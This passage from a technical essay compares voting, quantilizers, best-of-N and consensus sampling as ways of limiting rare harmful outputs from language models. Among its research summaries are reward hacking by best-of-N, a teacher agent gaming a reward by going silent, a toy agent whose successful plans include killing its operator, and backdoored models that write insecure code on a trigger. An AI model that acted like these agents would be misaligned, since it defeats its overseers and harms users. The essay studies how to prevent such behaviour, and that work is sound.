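| 3 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 25 | almost 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Three votes remove nearly all the harm from the 990 prompts, while every extra pair of votes increases the harm from the ten bad prompts. The total is therefore lowest at three samples (6.78), slightly higher at five (6.84), and climbs towards ten as the number of samples grows. Going from five samples to 25 would add between one and two harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, though an operator who had seen harm fall by more than half between one sample and five might reasonably expect a further improvement.

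Voting still produces fewer harmful answers than a single sample here at every number of votes. With 25 bad prompts instead of ten, however, unlimited voting would produce 25 harmful answers, slightly more than the single-sample average of 24.75. Voting also makes it less useful to retry a bad prompt. A second attempt with a single sample has a 40% chance of giving a harmless answer, whereas a very large vote will almost certainly repeat the harmful one.

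The same table applies if the rare answers are brilliant instead of harmful. Users would receive 15.9 brilliant answers with one sample per prompt and 6.8 with a vote of five.

A forecast based on the average harm rate can be far too low. In this example the average is 1.59%, from which the formula for five votes predicts 0.04 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts. The true figure is more than 170 times higher, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from ten prompts whose harm rates are far above the average.

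According to a jury theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding votes never makes results worse on balance if prompts on which the model is right 60% of the time are at least as common as prompts on which it is right 40% of the time, and likewise for 70% and 30% and every other such pair. The example doesn't meet this condition because it has ten prompts with a harm probability of 60% and none with 40%. If ten of the other 990 prompts had a harm probability of 40% instead of 1%, the improvement on those ten would exactly cancel the damage on the bad ten, and more votes would never raise total harm.

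*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived this rise and fall for mixtures of easy and hard questions. It also found the reverse, where accuracy falls at first and later recovers. This can happen when the model is nearly always wrong on the hard questions and only just better than chance on the easy ones, because a few votes settle the hard questions wrongly while the easy ones need many votes to come out right. A trial with few votes per question can therefore wrongly suggest that adding more will help, or that it will hurt.

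Mistakes do concentrate like this in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether coding agents' work met a list of yes-or-no criteria, and ran it nine times on each. The judge was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria, and a vote of seven raised its accuracy on these to 99.6%. It was usually wrong on the other 19.8%, where a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of nine never. The vote of nine was bound to fail because the study sorted the criteria by the same nine runs. But single verdicts on these criteria were also wrong nearly every time, so no number of votes would fix the problem. Operators who use a vote to steady a safety judge are likely to have the same problem.

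Liu gives a test for whether a small vote will help, which requires the operator to draw and label only two samples for each of many test prompts. If pairs with exactly one bad answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two, a vote of three is certain to beat a single sample on average, provided that all good answers count as the same answer and all bad ones do too. In the 1,000-prompt example, about 24 pairs would have one harmful answer and about four would have two, so the test correctly indicates that a vote of three would help. With real data, the operator also has to allow for chance in the counts. The test is much less informative about large votes. Two samples per prompt can't distinguish a harm probability just below one half from one just above it, but a large enough vote would almost always select a good answer in the first case and a harmful one in the second.

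### Samples from one model share its biases

Sixteen samples from one model are more like one expert giving an opinion sixteen times than like sixteen independent experts, though people often justify voting with the second comparison. The random draws differ, but the training, blind spots and prompt are the same for every sample.

Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, studied one such blind spot. Language models tend to use some parts of a long input and neglect others, which is known as position bias. Byerly and Khashabi gave eight models from 2024 long reports, stories and collections of documents, drew eight samples per question, and compared the selected answer with a greedy one. Only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset improved by a statistically significant amount.

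To isolate the cause, they moved the one document that contained the answer to different places among 10, 20 or 30 documents and asked the models to identify it. The further back the document was, the less often the models found it. When it came last of 30, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases, so no selection rule could have picked a correct one. Drawing 16 samples instead of eight lowered accuracy on this task, as the formula predicts for questions that the model usually gets wrong. Since only the document's position had changed, the difficulty of the question can't explain the pattern.

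In one example from the study, the question was who wrote the first declaration of human rights. The expected answer, Cyrus, was in the last of 20 documents, but seven of the eight samples relied on the first document, which was about the United Nations declaration of the 1940s. Many people would give the same answer as those samples without any position bias, so the example is weaker evidence of that bias than the counts are.

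The comparison is also a little unfair to voting. The samples used a temperature of 1.0 and the baseline used greedy decoding, so the higher temperature may have caused some of the damage. For most tasks, GPT-4o picked the best of the eight samples instead of counting votes. But the one multiple-choice task did use a true majority vote, and no model improved significantly on that task either.

Byerly and Khashabi describe the errors as correlated and conclude that voting's independence assumption fails. The same data also fit a description that keeps independence but says competence fails whenever the answer is in a position the model neglects. This second description suggests a possible remedy, which is to shuffle the documents before each sample. The document with the answer would then sometimes land in a position the model doesn't neglect, and the model might be right more often than not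 on a question it had gotten wrong nearly every time. Byerly and Khashabi did not test this, and shuffling would not correct a false belief the model acquired in training, which stays the same in any order.

### A wrong dose in a typical answer

The calculation so far assumes that the selection rule puts harmful and harmless answers in different groups. A rule that compares whole texts may not do this, because a harmful answer can differ from a harmless one by a single digit.

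The word-overlap score in ModeX, which penalises a paraphrase far more than an added "not", has the same weakness with doses. "Take 5 mg of the drug twice a day" and "take 50 mg of the drug twice a day" have a similarity of 1.96 out of 3. A wrong dose lowers the score even less in longer texts, and two 300-word answers that differ only in one dose score about 2.96.

If every sample used the same wording, the samples with the common dose would still be slightly more similar to the rest, and one of them would win. Real samples vary in many ways at once, and the differences in wording outweigh the difference in dose. Suppose 5% of samples give a dose ten times too high and the similarity measure ignores numbers, so the winner depends only on the rest of the text. If the wording is unrelated to the dosing error, the winner has the wrong dose 5% of the time, as often as a single sample. A vote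 on the dose itself would cut that to 0.12% with five samples.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) observed this failure in translation between German and English, in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and selected the medoid, measuring similarity with COMET, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. One German sentence gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the selected translation gave 1980. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number or name, but the selected translation did not.

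They then checked the numbers in about 2,000 selected translations by hand. With two older measures, which count shared words or letters, 4.4% and 4.6% of the numbers were wrong. With COMET, a more sophisticated measure, the figure was 7.2% for one version and 16.6% for a newer one.

They found the reason by making small changes to correct translations and recording how far COMET's score dropped. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 points on average, compared with 0.232 for an ordinary noun. Replacing one correct human translation with another moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down, so a harmless rewording changed it more than a wrong number did. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 examples with deliberate errors helped, but the older measures still did better.

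Newer tools for comparing texts have similar weaknesses. Many systems use an embedding model, as Ahmed and Elafifi did to group answers by meaning. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of these models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question, for example, was who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave an investor either a 20% stake or a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder than what a vote requires, since it involves recognizing that 20 is more than 15 and not just that 20 and 5 are different, but the result suggests that numbers have little influence on the comparison.

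A missing "no" can have just as little effect. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three embedding models and got similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. A vague answer can also score as similar to a specific one. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives the example of "medication" and "acetaminophen 500 mg every 6 hours", of which only the second tells a patient what to take.

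Having a judge model score each sample against a checklist would not fully solve this, because checklists miss many of the same errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and rescored the answers on three standard benchmarks. The most common result was no change in score, in one case even for a dose a hundred times too high. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the checklists caught least often, although clinicians who reviewed a sample of these errors agreed that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Checking each claim against search results did better, flagging about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs of answers that the checklist had scored equally. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so it is unclear how many of the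 flags were false alarms.

None of these studies measures how often a similarity vote gives a chatbot's users a wrong dose, and the translation experiment is the closest evidence. A sensible precaution is to extract critical details, such as drug, dose and frequency, from every sample and count each separately, as a majority vote does with final answers. The system can then reject the selected text if its dose differs from the most common one. This catches errors only in the details that someone thought to extract. Farrow and colleagues found the same limitation in checklists, which worked best when they listed the specific fact that an error had changed.

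## How a vote differs from quantilization

A vote selects an answer only by how common it is or how similar it is to the rest. Many operators also have a score for each answer, for example from a reward model. Wachi and colleagues showed that always returning the highest-scoring answer can favour rare harmful ones. Quantilization is a compromise between following a score and behaving normally. It may make harm more likely, but only up to a limit the operator sets in advance, and the limit holds even if nobody knows which answers are harmful.

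Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If the agent is scored only on profit, its highest-scoring plan might also cause a market crash.

### Drawing from the top tenth

A quantilizer uses a score and a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as people who already do the job, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of what the trusted people would do. With q = 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer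 to always taking the highest-scoring action they might take.

Since the kept actions have a combined base probability of q, each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, except that an action on the boundary gets a smaller increase. All other actions drop to zero. For every action, therefore:

chance under the quantilizer ≤ base probability / q

Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that trusted traders come up with would cause a crash. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 100, and it reaches that rate only if all of these plans score in the top tenth. An agent that maximised the score would always choose such a plan if it were the most profitable.

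The limit also applies to average cost. If a crash costs $10 million, the traders' plans cost $10,000 on average, and the quantilizer's plans cost at most $100,000 on average. The limit holds for any cost that is never negative, so the operator doesn't have to list or recognise the possible harms.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same limit on average harm can achieve a higher average score. Suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If that action is the only harmful one, the rule's average harm is more than 1/q times that of the base distribution. A rule that stays within the limit for every possible assignment of harm must therefore keep every action at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score under those caps because it gives the best action its full allowance, then the second best,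 and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

### The same answers under different rules

This comparison between a vote and quantilization rests on reasoning from their definitions, not on experiments. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it partly rewards an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance. C therefore gets the highest score despite being the worst output, even though the score ranks A and B correctly.

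The table gives the results of several rules on this example. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one with the highest score.

| Rule | Chance of returning C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 2% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote of 5 | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best-of-4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best-of-16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| Best-of-100 | 87% | 0.47 |
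| Highest possible score | 100% | 0.40 |

The vote nearly eliminates C, but it doesn't favor A or B because they are equally common, so the average quality barely improves. The milder quantilizer doubles the chance of C but still produces much higher average quality, because the score ranks A and B correctly. If C were dangerous instead of mediocre, the vote would be the better choice.

A quantilizer is also more likely than a vote to return a rare good answer that scores well. If an excellent answer has a base probability of 1% and the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns it 10% of the time. A vote of five returns it about once in 100,000 prompts if all the other answers count as the same answer. The quantilizer would return a harmful answer with the same probability and score just as often, so its value depends on how accurate the score is.

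Best-of-N is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the example, best-of-10 would return C 18% of the time, against 20% for q = 0.1. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), it also comes close to the highest average score possible when the limit is on the average departure from the base model instead of on every answer.

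A vote among N samples is subject to the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, because it can return only one of the samples. When harmful answers are rare, the probability that the vote returns one is usually far below the cap. If harmful answers have a probability of 0.001 and all harmless ones count as the same answer, a vote of five returns a harmful answer about once in 100 million prompts.

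A rule based on similarity can still make a rare answer more likely. Suppose a model's samples are split evenly between "take one tablet in the morning" and "take one tablet in the evening", except for a rare one that reads "take one tablet in the morning and in the evening", which doubles the dose. If similarity is the share of distinct words in common, the double dose is the medoid of any set of three samples that contains one of each, because it overlaps more with each of the other two than they do with each other. With three samples, the rule therefore returns the double dose about 1.5 times as often as a single sample would. With N samples, the factor can in principle approach N if a rare answer resembles all the others more than they resemble one another.

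Searching for the single most probable text has no such cap. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001, always in the same words, while its harmless answers have so many wordings that none reaches 0.001. The search then returns the harmful answer every time, which makes it 1,000 times as likely as in a single sample. If the harmless answers were spread over even more wordings, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million could be returned every time, and the factor would be a million. The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found are a real example of this problem.

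A quantilizer's cap is useless when harm is common. With a harm probability of 20% and q = 0.1, the cap is 200%, which rules out nothing. A quantilizer could still remove even very common harm if the score ranked harmful answers low, but the cap doesn't guarantee this.

### What the score leaves out

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than its alternatives. Carey treats an action's true value as its score plus a part that the score misses. This part may be positive or negative, but Carey assumes that it averages at least −k under the base distribution. The reason is that people may leave something important out of the instructions for a task but will still do it when they demonstrate the task.

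Suppose the demonstrations average 50 points, the top tenth averages 80, and k is 2. Imitating the demonstrations guarantees an average true value of at least 48. If the hidden part can never be positive, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees at least 80 − 2/0.1, or 60. A smaller q can lower the guarantee. If the top hundredth averages 95 points, q = 0.01 guarantees only 95 − 2/0.01, or −105.

Suppose an action can also have a hidden benefit of up to 5 points. The guarantee for q = 0.1 then drops from 60 to 15, well below what imitation guarantees, because hidden benefits in the ordinary actions can offset severe harm in the top tenth when averaged. If 90% of actions have a hidden benefit of 5 and the top 10% have a hidden harm of 65, the average is still −2. Taylor knew of this weakness, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

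Carey's theorems cover three situations:

| Hidden part of an action's value | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a ceiling, harms may be unlimited | A quantilizer, with q chosen to suit the numbers |
| Harms have a limit, benefits may be unlimited | Either imitation or taking the highest score |
| Both may be unlimited | Imitation only |

In the second situation, choosing the highest score is defensible because the operator knows how bad the worst outcome could be, and imitation is defensible because it keeps every hidden benefit at its original frequency. A quantilizer makes some of those benefits rarer without getting the full advantage of the highest score. In the third situation, any departure from imitation makes some actions more common and others rarer. The guarantee fails because the more common actions might carry enormous hidden harm and the rarer ones enormous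 hidden benefit.

An unusual answer can be good in ways the score doesn't measure. A research proposal, for example, may get a low score from a reward model and later turn out to be important. A quantilizer drops it because of its low score, and a vote drops it because it is rare. Only a single random sample returns it as often as the model produces it. Carey's result for the third situation applies to every rule other than imitation, including a vote. So a vote also gives no worst-case guarantee to an operator who thinks that rare answers could be enormously valuable in ways nobody can score.

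However, a guarantee covers the worst case, and a rule without one can still work well. Hidden benefits are also fairly limited in most commercial tasks, such as answering a refund request, where a reply is unlikely to contain a discovery.

### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a score that differs from the real goal. In a driving game, the car has to get over a hill quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In another game, a one-legged robot should hop as far and for as long as possible, but the score rewards leaning forward. In a pinball game, the score is the game's own, but the designer wants the player to earn points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns them forever.

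In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score exploited it. The car stayed on the hill to the right instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of human play by score and trained a network to imitate the best. Carey had 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

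The quantilizers did better on the real goal than the maximising agents in all three games. But only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01, which learned from roughly the best 38 recordings, clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings. Larger values of q made little difference for the robot, and the quantilizers for the other two games did somewhat worse than imitation.

Oddly, pinball is the only one of the three where a quantilizer has a theoretical guarantee, because avoiding the bumper trick can't earn a hidden bonus. Small samples probably explain part of the gap between theory and results. A tenth of the pinball recordings is only 38 games, and a network that learns from so few may play badly even if those games were well chosen. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents the worst exploits, but weak evidence that quantilization improves on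 imitation.

### Copies and long sequences

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* objected that a clever system could fill the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. Another commenter replied that the system draws its actions from a model of what trusted people do rather than writing the list itself. The definition of a quantilizer supports this reply, because the top tenth is a tenth of the probability, not of the number of actions. If an action with a base probability of 0.001 is split into a thousand equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in a million and the total stays the same. The reply fails if the system under suspicion also generates the candidates. A vote would fail then too, because every extra copy would count as another vote.

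The same reader suggested leaving out the highest-scoring actions and drawing from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This would avoid the dangerous actions if they were all at the very top, but the reader expected the lower band to contain bad actions too in most cases. Taylor's theorem also implies that moving the band lowers the average score without improving the guarantee.

Repeated choices are a more serious difficulty, which Taylor acknowledged. With q = 0.1, two choices in a row can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, and ten choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. If each choice causes harm separately, the total expected harm still stays within ten times that of the base distribution. But it can exceed that limit when the harm comes only from a combination of choices, such as a series of trades that are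 harmless individually but cause a crash together.

An operator can keep the limit from multiplying by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps, but the results improve less. Suppose a plan consists of two choices, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ordinary behaviour averages 1 in total. Drawing from the top tenth at each choice averages 1.90, while drawing from the top tenth of all pairs averages 1.70. Voting at every step also lets the limit multiply, and a sequence of typical steps may even be very untypical as a whole. If a coin slightly favours heads, for example, heads is the most typical result of each flip, but 100 heads in a row is very untypical.

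A quantilizer can fail on long tasks even when it ranks whole plans. Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, gives a deliberately simplified model of an agent that must build a tower by placing bricks without a break. At each step under the base distribution, the agent places a normal brick with probability one quarter, places a wobbly brick with probability one quarter, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it kills the human operator and places a normal brick. Unless killed, the operator knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. Kwa then draws a random plan from those that succeed.

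While the operator is alive, only normal bricks lead to success. After the operator is killed, both normal and wobbly bricks do, so each extra brick roughly doubles the odds that a successful plan includes the killing. The chance of this is about 4% with 60 bricks and 99.9% with 75. If wobbly bricks were harmless and killing the operator gave no advantage, the chance would stay negligible for any realistic number of bricks.

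This is consistent with Taylor's theorem. Only about one in 10⁴² random sequences of 75 steps produces a tower, so q is about 10⁻⁴² and the theorem's limit on harm is too high to give any protection. If the plans came instead from skilled builders who succeed half the time, selecting the successful ones would at most double the probability of harm. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that trusted people can already do reasonably well, and offers little protection on tasks far beyond their ability.

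### Whether the base distribution is safe

All the guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so someone has to supply a safe one, and the obvious candidate is a language model trained to imitate human writing. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests asking such a model to describe how a good person would do the task, but points out that it may write as someone who only believes they are good. Jermyn also argues that any gain in ability comes with a matching loss of safety, because a smaller q can bring out either a brilliant biologist's best idea or a deceptive AI that the model is imitating.

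Jermyn is also concerned about cost. Selecting from the best thousandth takes about 1,000 samples per answer, and the same money might achieve more if spent on a larger model. One reply to Jermyn's post is that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than a system that maximises a score, in cases where the model they sample from is safe and the task doesn't need a very small q. They were never supposed to be safer than the model itself.

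An unusual prompt can weaken the guarantee even before any selection. Carey observes that a text generator such as GPT-3 can count as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. If only one human text in a billion opens like the prompt, the guarantee permits harm to be up to a billion times as common in the answer as in human writing generally.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object more fundamentally, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that staying close to an imitation of a safe person may not keep a system close to the person. In a new situation, an imitator must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. A system that maximises a reward can then seek out those actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something new happens, a simple strategy for getting nearly the maximum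 reward can remain surprisingly close to an ideal imitator's behaviour, however safe the person was. More training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues measured closeness by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new system is than the base model to produce an output, averaged over the new system's outputs. In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence to 10 or 20 units over a 256-token conversation.

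The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. When it was silent, the student usually became silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the pattern used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used little, because after a few silent turns the base model assigned a higher probability to further silence. Another model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the 10-unit agent in 84.7% of pairs, and over the 20-unit agent in 88.7%. A divergence of 10 corresponds to outputs that are about 22,000 times more likely than before, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student.

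Those allowances are large for a quantilizer. With q = 0.1, the divergence is at most 2.3, and a divergence of 10 corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000. The experiment is therefore a warning about strong optimisation more than about mild quantilizers. If an imitator gives a terrible action a probability of one in a million when the true probability is zero, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises it to at most one in 100,000. A vote would normally reduce it, unless the imitator was wrong about what people usually do.

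Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base distribution, which they describe as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Each action gets the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted person assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 15% and 0%, the action gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to this distribution is at least as close to the real person's behavior.

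When they proposed this version, nobody could run it, because the exact calculation is impractical and they knew of no reliable approximation. They also accept that it would limit how far a system could surpass people. The principle is similar to requiring several models to agree, and in both cases one model's disagreement is enough to exclude an unusual good action.

### Typicality as a brake on reward hacking

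Quantilizers have had little direct use. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N, however, is common and has the weakness that Taylor wanted to avoid. Drawing more samples can lead to reward hacking, where the winning answer exploits a flaw in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where more samples start to do harm. In the example with outputs A, B and C, this threshold is four samples.

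One remedy, soft best-of-N, draws at random among the samples but favours high scores, so one overestimated score doesn't determine the result. It is in effect a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to robot-control models, with 75 candidate actions at a time, after finding that selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grew.

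Another remedy gives typicality a direct role in the score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the sample with the highest value of:

reward + β × average similarity to all the samples

This method is ordinary best-of-N when β is zero and returns the medoid when β is very large. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.4, while another has 0.8 and 0.7. The first wins with β = 0, but with β = 0.5 the totals are 1.10 and 1.15, so the second wins. Unlike a plain vote, this method can still choose an unusual answer if its reward is high enough.

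Carey had warned that maximising a weighted sum of this kind can do arbitrarily badly, because it may choose an action that the base distribution almost never produces. Jinnai and colleagues' method limits this risk by choosing among N samples, which makes any answer at most N times as likely as before.

They use similarity because a measure based on probability treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs. In their tests on 1,000 prompts with 128 samples each, answers farther from the centre of the samples had lower average similarity to the others, with a correlation of −0.85 on the most detailed version of the measure. Average similarity was only weakly related to the answer's probability. The correlation with distance isn't surprising, because similarity and distance both come from numerical representations of the same texts, but the weak relationship with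 probability is further evidence that the most typical answer and the most probable text are different.

Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with two small models on general instructions and on separate sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They chose answers with weak reward models and judged the results with a stronger one, whose rankings had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of the weak models. The combined rule beat both best-of-N and the medoid in a wide range of settings. Because the judge was another reward model, the tests show that adding typicality brings a weak score closer to a better one, but not that it prevents harm. The similarity measure also relied on an embedding model, and such models often fail to detect a wrong number or a missing "not".

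Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise atypical answers in another way. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity when it processes ordinary answers. The network predicts accurately for text like its training examples and poorly for strange text, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. They subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and return the answer with the highest result.

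They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with up to 512 samples per problem, using GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Smallest prediction error | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
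| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Selecting by reward alone reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 1.7%. The penalty prevented much of the damage there and most of it on GSM8K, but large numbers of samples still weren't worthwhile, since every rule did worse with 512 samples than at its best. Surprisingly, ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error did best on two of the three sets. The network had learned only from answers to GSM8K problems, so this advantage carried over to tasks it had never seen. The advantage probably came as much from the weakness of the reward model as from the value of typicality. On GSM8K, where the reward model was more useful, combining the reward with the penalty worked better than using either alone.

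Yu and colleagues criticise methods that force the whole distribution of selected answers to stay close to the model's usual output, because these methods also block better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty compares each answer with ordinary answers to many other problems, whereas a vote compares it with the other samples for the same prompt. A solution that uses normal-looking steps to reach a final answer no other sample reached would therefore lose a vote but might get almost no penalty. A correct solution that uses an original method could still get a large penalty.

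## Requiring several models to agree

Votes, quantilizers and best-of-N all inherit the faults of the model they sample from. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training to add a backdoor, so that the model writes insecure code when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Nearly every sample for such a prompt is harmful, so a vote returns harmful code. A model from another company probably lacks the backdoor and almost never writes such code for the same prompt. By requiring several models to agree, an operator can therefore screen out harm that is typical of one model but very rare in others.

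A majority vote across models is enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for long texts, because two models practically never write the same page. Consensus sampling, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, instead compares the probabilities that the models assign to a text. A language model can compute the probability of any text, even one it didn't write, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Kalai and colleagues point out that a person can't look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that picture.

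### The algorithm, line by line

The operator chooses three numbers: k, the number of models; s, the number of them assumed to be safe; and R, the maximum number of attempts. The operator doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the system then does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer from it. This is the same as drawing from the average of the k models.
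2. It computes the probability of that answer under each of the k models.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these figures divided by the mean of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again, up to R times.
5. If it has rejected R answers, it abstains, meaning that it returns no answer.

The table shows the third step for three models, two of them assumed to be safe.

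| Probability of the answer under each model | Mean of the lowest two | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.1003 | 50% |
| 0.3, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1007 | 1% |

Two models are fairly likely to give the answer in the middle row, so the system accepts it half the time. Only one model is at all likely to give the answer in the bottom row, so the system nearly always rejects it.

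The chance that a single attempt both draws and accepts a particular answer is the mean of all k probabilities times the chance of acceptance. The mean of all k cancels out, which leaves the mean of the s lowest. That figure can't be higher than the mean for any other choice of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all harmful answers and all R attempts gives the guarantee:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

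Suppose two models write insecure code once in a million answers and the third always does. Picking a model at random would return insecure code a third of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 10 returns it at most once in 100,000 answers. The limit has the same form as a quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q, and it also holds for every possible definition of harm. Here, though, the trusted source is an unidentified group of s models.

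This limit is useful only if the safe models' risk is tiny. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak may have about a 5% chance of working on current models, and a limit of ten times that would offer no protection. They intend the method for harms that a safe model would practically never produce, such as hidden messages and deliberate vulnerabilities in code. It also suits backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Many jailbreaks, however, work on models from several companies.

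### The median as the underlying idea

One extreme number can move an average by any amount, but its effect on a median is limited. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why agreement helps. They give each possible answer a weight equal to the median of its probabilities under the k models, then scale the weights so that they add up to one. In the table, the answer in the middle row gets a weight of 0.1 before scaling, and the one in the bottom row gets 0.001.

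If two of three models are safe, the median always lies between the two safe models' probabilities, whatever the third model does. The same is true of any safe majority. A harmful answer can therefore never get more weight than the safe models' probabilities for it added together, and this leads to a theorem:

risk of the median distribution ≤ sum of the safe models' risks / overlap

The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. If two safe models each have a risk of 0.1% and their overlap is 0.8, the limit is 0.25%. The overlap matters because when it is small, every answer has a small median, and scaling the weights up to sum to 1 then raises the probability of harmful answers too.

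Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution, so consensus sampling is the practical substitute. Its limit on risk holds even without a majority of safe models, but in that case the unsafe models can make the system abstain.

### Abstention as the price of safety

If a single attempt produces an accepted answer with probability Z, the system abstains after R attempts with probability (1 − Z)^R. Suppose one ordinary model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, another does the reverse, and a malicious model always answers X. With s = 2, the two lowest probabilities are 0 and 0.4 for both A and B, so each has a mean of 0.2. For X, both are 0, so the system never returns it. Z is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the system abstains 60% of the time with one attempt, 13% with four and 0.6% with ten.

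More attempts reduce abstention but raise the upper limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. A system that never abstains can have a risk of up to 1/Z times that of the safe models, or 2.5 times in this example.

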